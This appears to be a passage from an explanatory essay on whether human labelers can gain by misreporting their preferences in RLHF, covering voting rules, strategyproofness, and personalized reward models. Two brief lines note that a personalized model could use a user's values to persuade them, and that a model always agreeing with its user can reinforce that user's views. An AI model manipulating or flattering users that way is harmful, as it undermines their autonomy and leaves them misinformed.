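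Removing the noise isn't enough if the developer then trains the model to find the highest-scoring response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled fitting ranks responses by Borda count, even if each person always picks the response they prefer. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and that each response can have its own score.

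Suppose three people rank three responses in the order a, b, c and two people rank them b, a, c. Response a beats b with 60% of the vote and c with 100%, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 80%, while b's is 70%. If the two people claim to prefer c to a, a's Borda count falls to 60% and b wins. The lie doesn't hurt them because the model never gives c. If the model had to choose between a and c on some queries, the same lie would make it give c more often, which the two people don't want.

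| | Labels | What the developer does with them | Can lying help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, without noise | Which of two responses each person prefers | Fits one vector, which sets the odds of each response | No |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, with noise | The same, with random errors | The same | Yes |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Which of two responses each person prefers | Fits one score per response and picks the highest | Yes |
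| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Noisy choices, kept separate for each labeler | Fits one vector per labeler and optimizes the total or the minimum | Yes |

Chatbot training is closer to the last two rows. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers also replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's choice before fitting. In the idealized case, this ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, which is *Copeland's rule*. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that people can manipulate this rule too when there are three or more responses.

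Real labels are also noisy, as the kidney respondents and the annotators that Ghafouri and colleagues studied showed. The strategyproofness result therefore gives conditions under which pooled RLHF would be safe from lies, but current practice doesn't meet them.

### What the guarantees depend on

All of Wojtowicz and colleagues' results assume that utility is linear in a fixed list of features. If training also changes how the model represents responses, or the list leaves out something people care about, the guarantees hold only approximately. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested linearity by adding the square of every feature, which raised accuracy on the kidney data from 87.8% to 89.1%. If people's utilities did include the squares, ignoring them would reduce total welfare by only 1.1% there and by at most 4.0% in the other datasets. These small losses are reassuring about curved preferences,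 but the test can't detect the effects of features that nobody measured.

To put the result of the vote into a single model, the developer also has to know which queries it will receive and how often, because the model matches the votes only on average over the assumed queries. Voting itself doesn't require this knowledge, since an honest vote is best on each query separately. If actual use differs from what was assumed, the model's impact changes and honesty may no longer be optimal. The same problem arises in RLHF when the training queries differ from those after release, because labelers can then shift the fitted vector by lying about queries the model will rarely receive.

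Whoever draws up the list of queries therefore has influence that strategyproofness doesn't limit. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness in pooled RLHF, where adding near-copies of one response to the comparisons can change the scores of other responses.

Two further assumptions matter for language models. The first is that the model chooses between two responses, whereas a chatbot composes its own. With three or more possible responses, a majority vote on each query is no longer strategyproof, although a random dictatorship still is. The second is that the developer knows everyone's reward vector, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. If the developer has to fit the vectors instead, someone with a weak preference can still gain by exaggerating it, as Rosa did, to make sure the developer gets its sign right.

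### Giving each person their own model

Some disagreements don't require a collective decision. Barreto and colleagues consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A single model can always give the majority's response, which leaves 49% unhappy every time, or alternate between the two, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A model that adapts to each user can satisfy all of them.

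With the method described earlier, the developer only has to fit the weights for each new user. The developer also doesn't have to train a whole model for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes options that take less compute, such as generating several responses with one shared model and using the user's own reward model to select the best.

If a person's report affects only their own model, and they care only about that model, they have no reason to misrepresent their preferences. Each person is a dictator over only what they receive. Other people's reports can't change their options, so no one can gain by coordinating reports or creating fake accounts.

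It isn't clear how much personalization current data can support. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On 200 Community Alignment annotators, the shared part predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the starting reward model. Adding the personal part changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal part didn't help on PRISM either.

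The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In an artificial dataset with built-in disagreements, personal vectors predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared vector predicted only 52%. Eldagla and colleagues note that the method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the model represents differently. Their result also raises doubt about the 26% loss Wojtowicz and colleagues found on Community Alignment. They fitted 15 weights to an average of 57 choices per person, so some of the disagreement between the fitted vectors may be noise.

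Even when personalization works, people can have reasons to lie:

- **Shared features.** People whose comparisons shape the shared features affect everyone's model. Only those who join after the developer freezes the features affect no one else's.
- **Concern about other people's models.** Someone may want every chatbot to refuse a certain request, not just their own. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies recommender systems in which users distort their ratings to benefit others, even though each user gets individual recommendations.
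- **A provider with other aims.** *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who offers people incentives based on their inferred profiles, which gives them a reason to imitate someone else's profile. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns that a model that knows a user's values could use them to persuade that user. Someone who expects this may prefer to hide their values.

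Dividing people into groups solves less of the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that cluster annotators and fit one reward model per cluster. Each model still has to combine the preferences of its cluster's members, and people may misreport to get into a different cluster. Picking one of these models at random resembles a random dictatorship, but it is strategyproof only if people's reports can't change the clusters, their weights or how each cluster decides.

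Many decisions have to be the same for everyone. A hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, even if survey respondents would choose different ones, and a driverless car that follows its passenger's values also affects pedestrians. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) starts with personalized reward models but uses them to represent potential members of a jury. If the jury's verdict applies to everybody, its members have the same reasons to misreport as any other voters. Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit personalization, since a model that always agrees with its user can reinforce the user's existing views. Setting those limits is also a collective choice, so people who disagree about them still need an aggregation rule.
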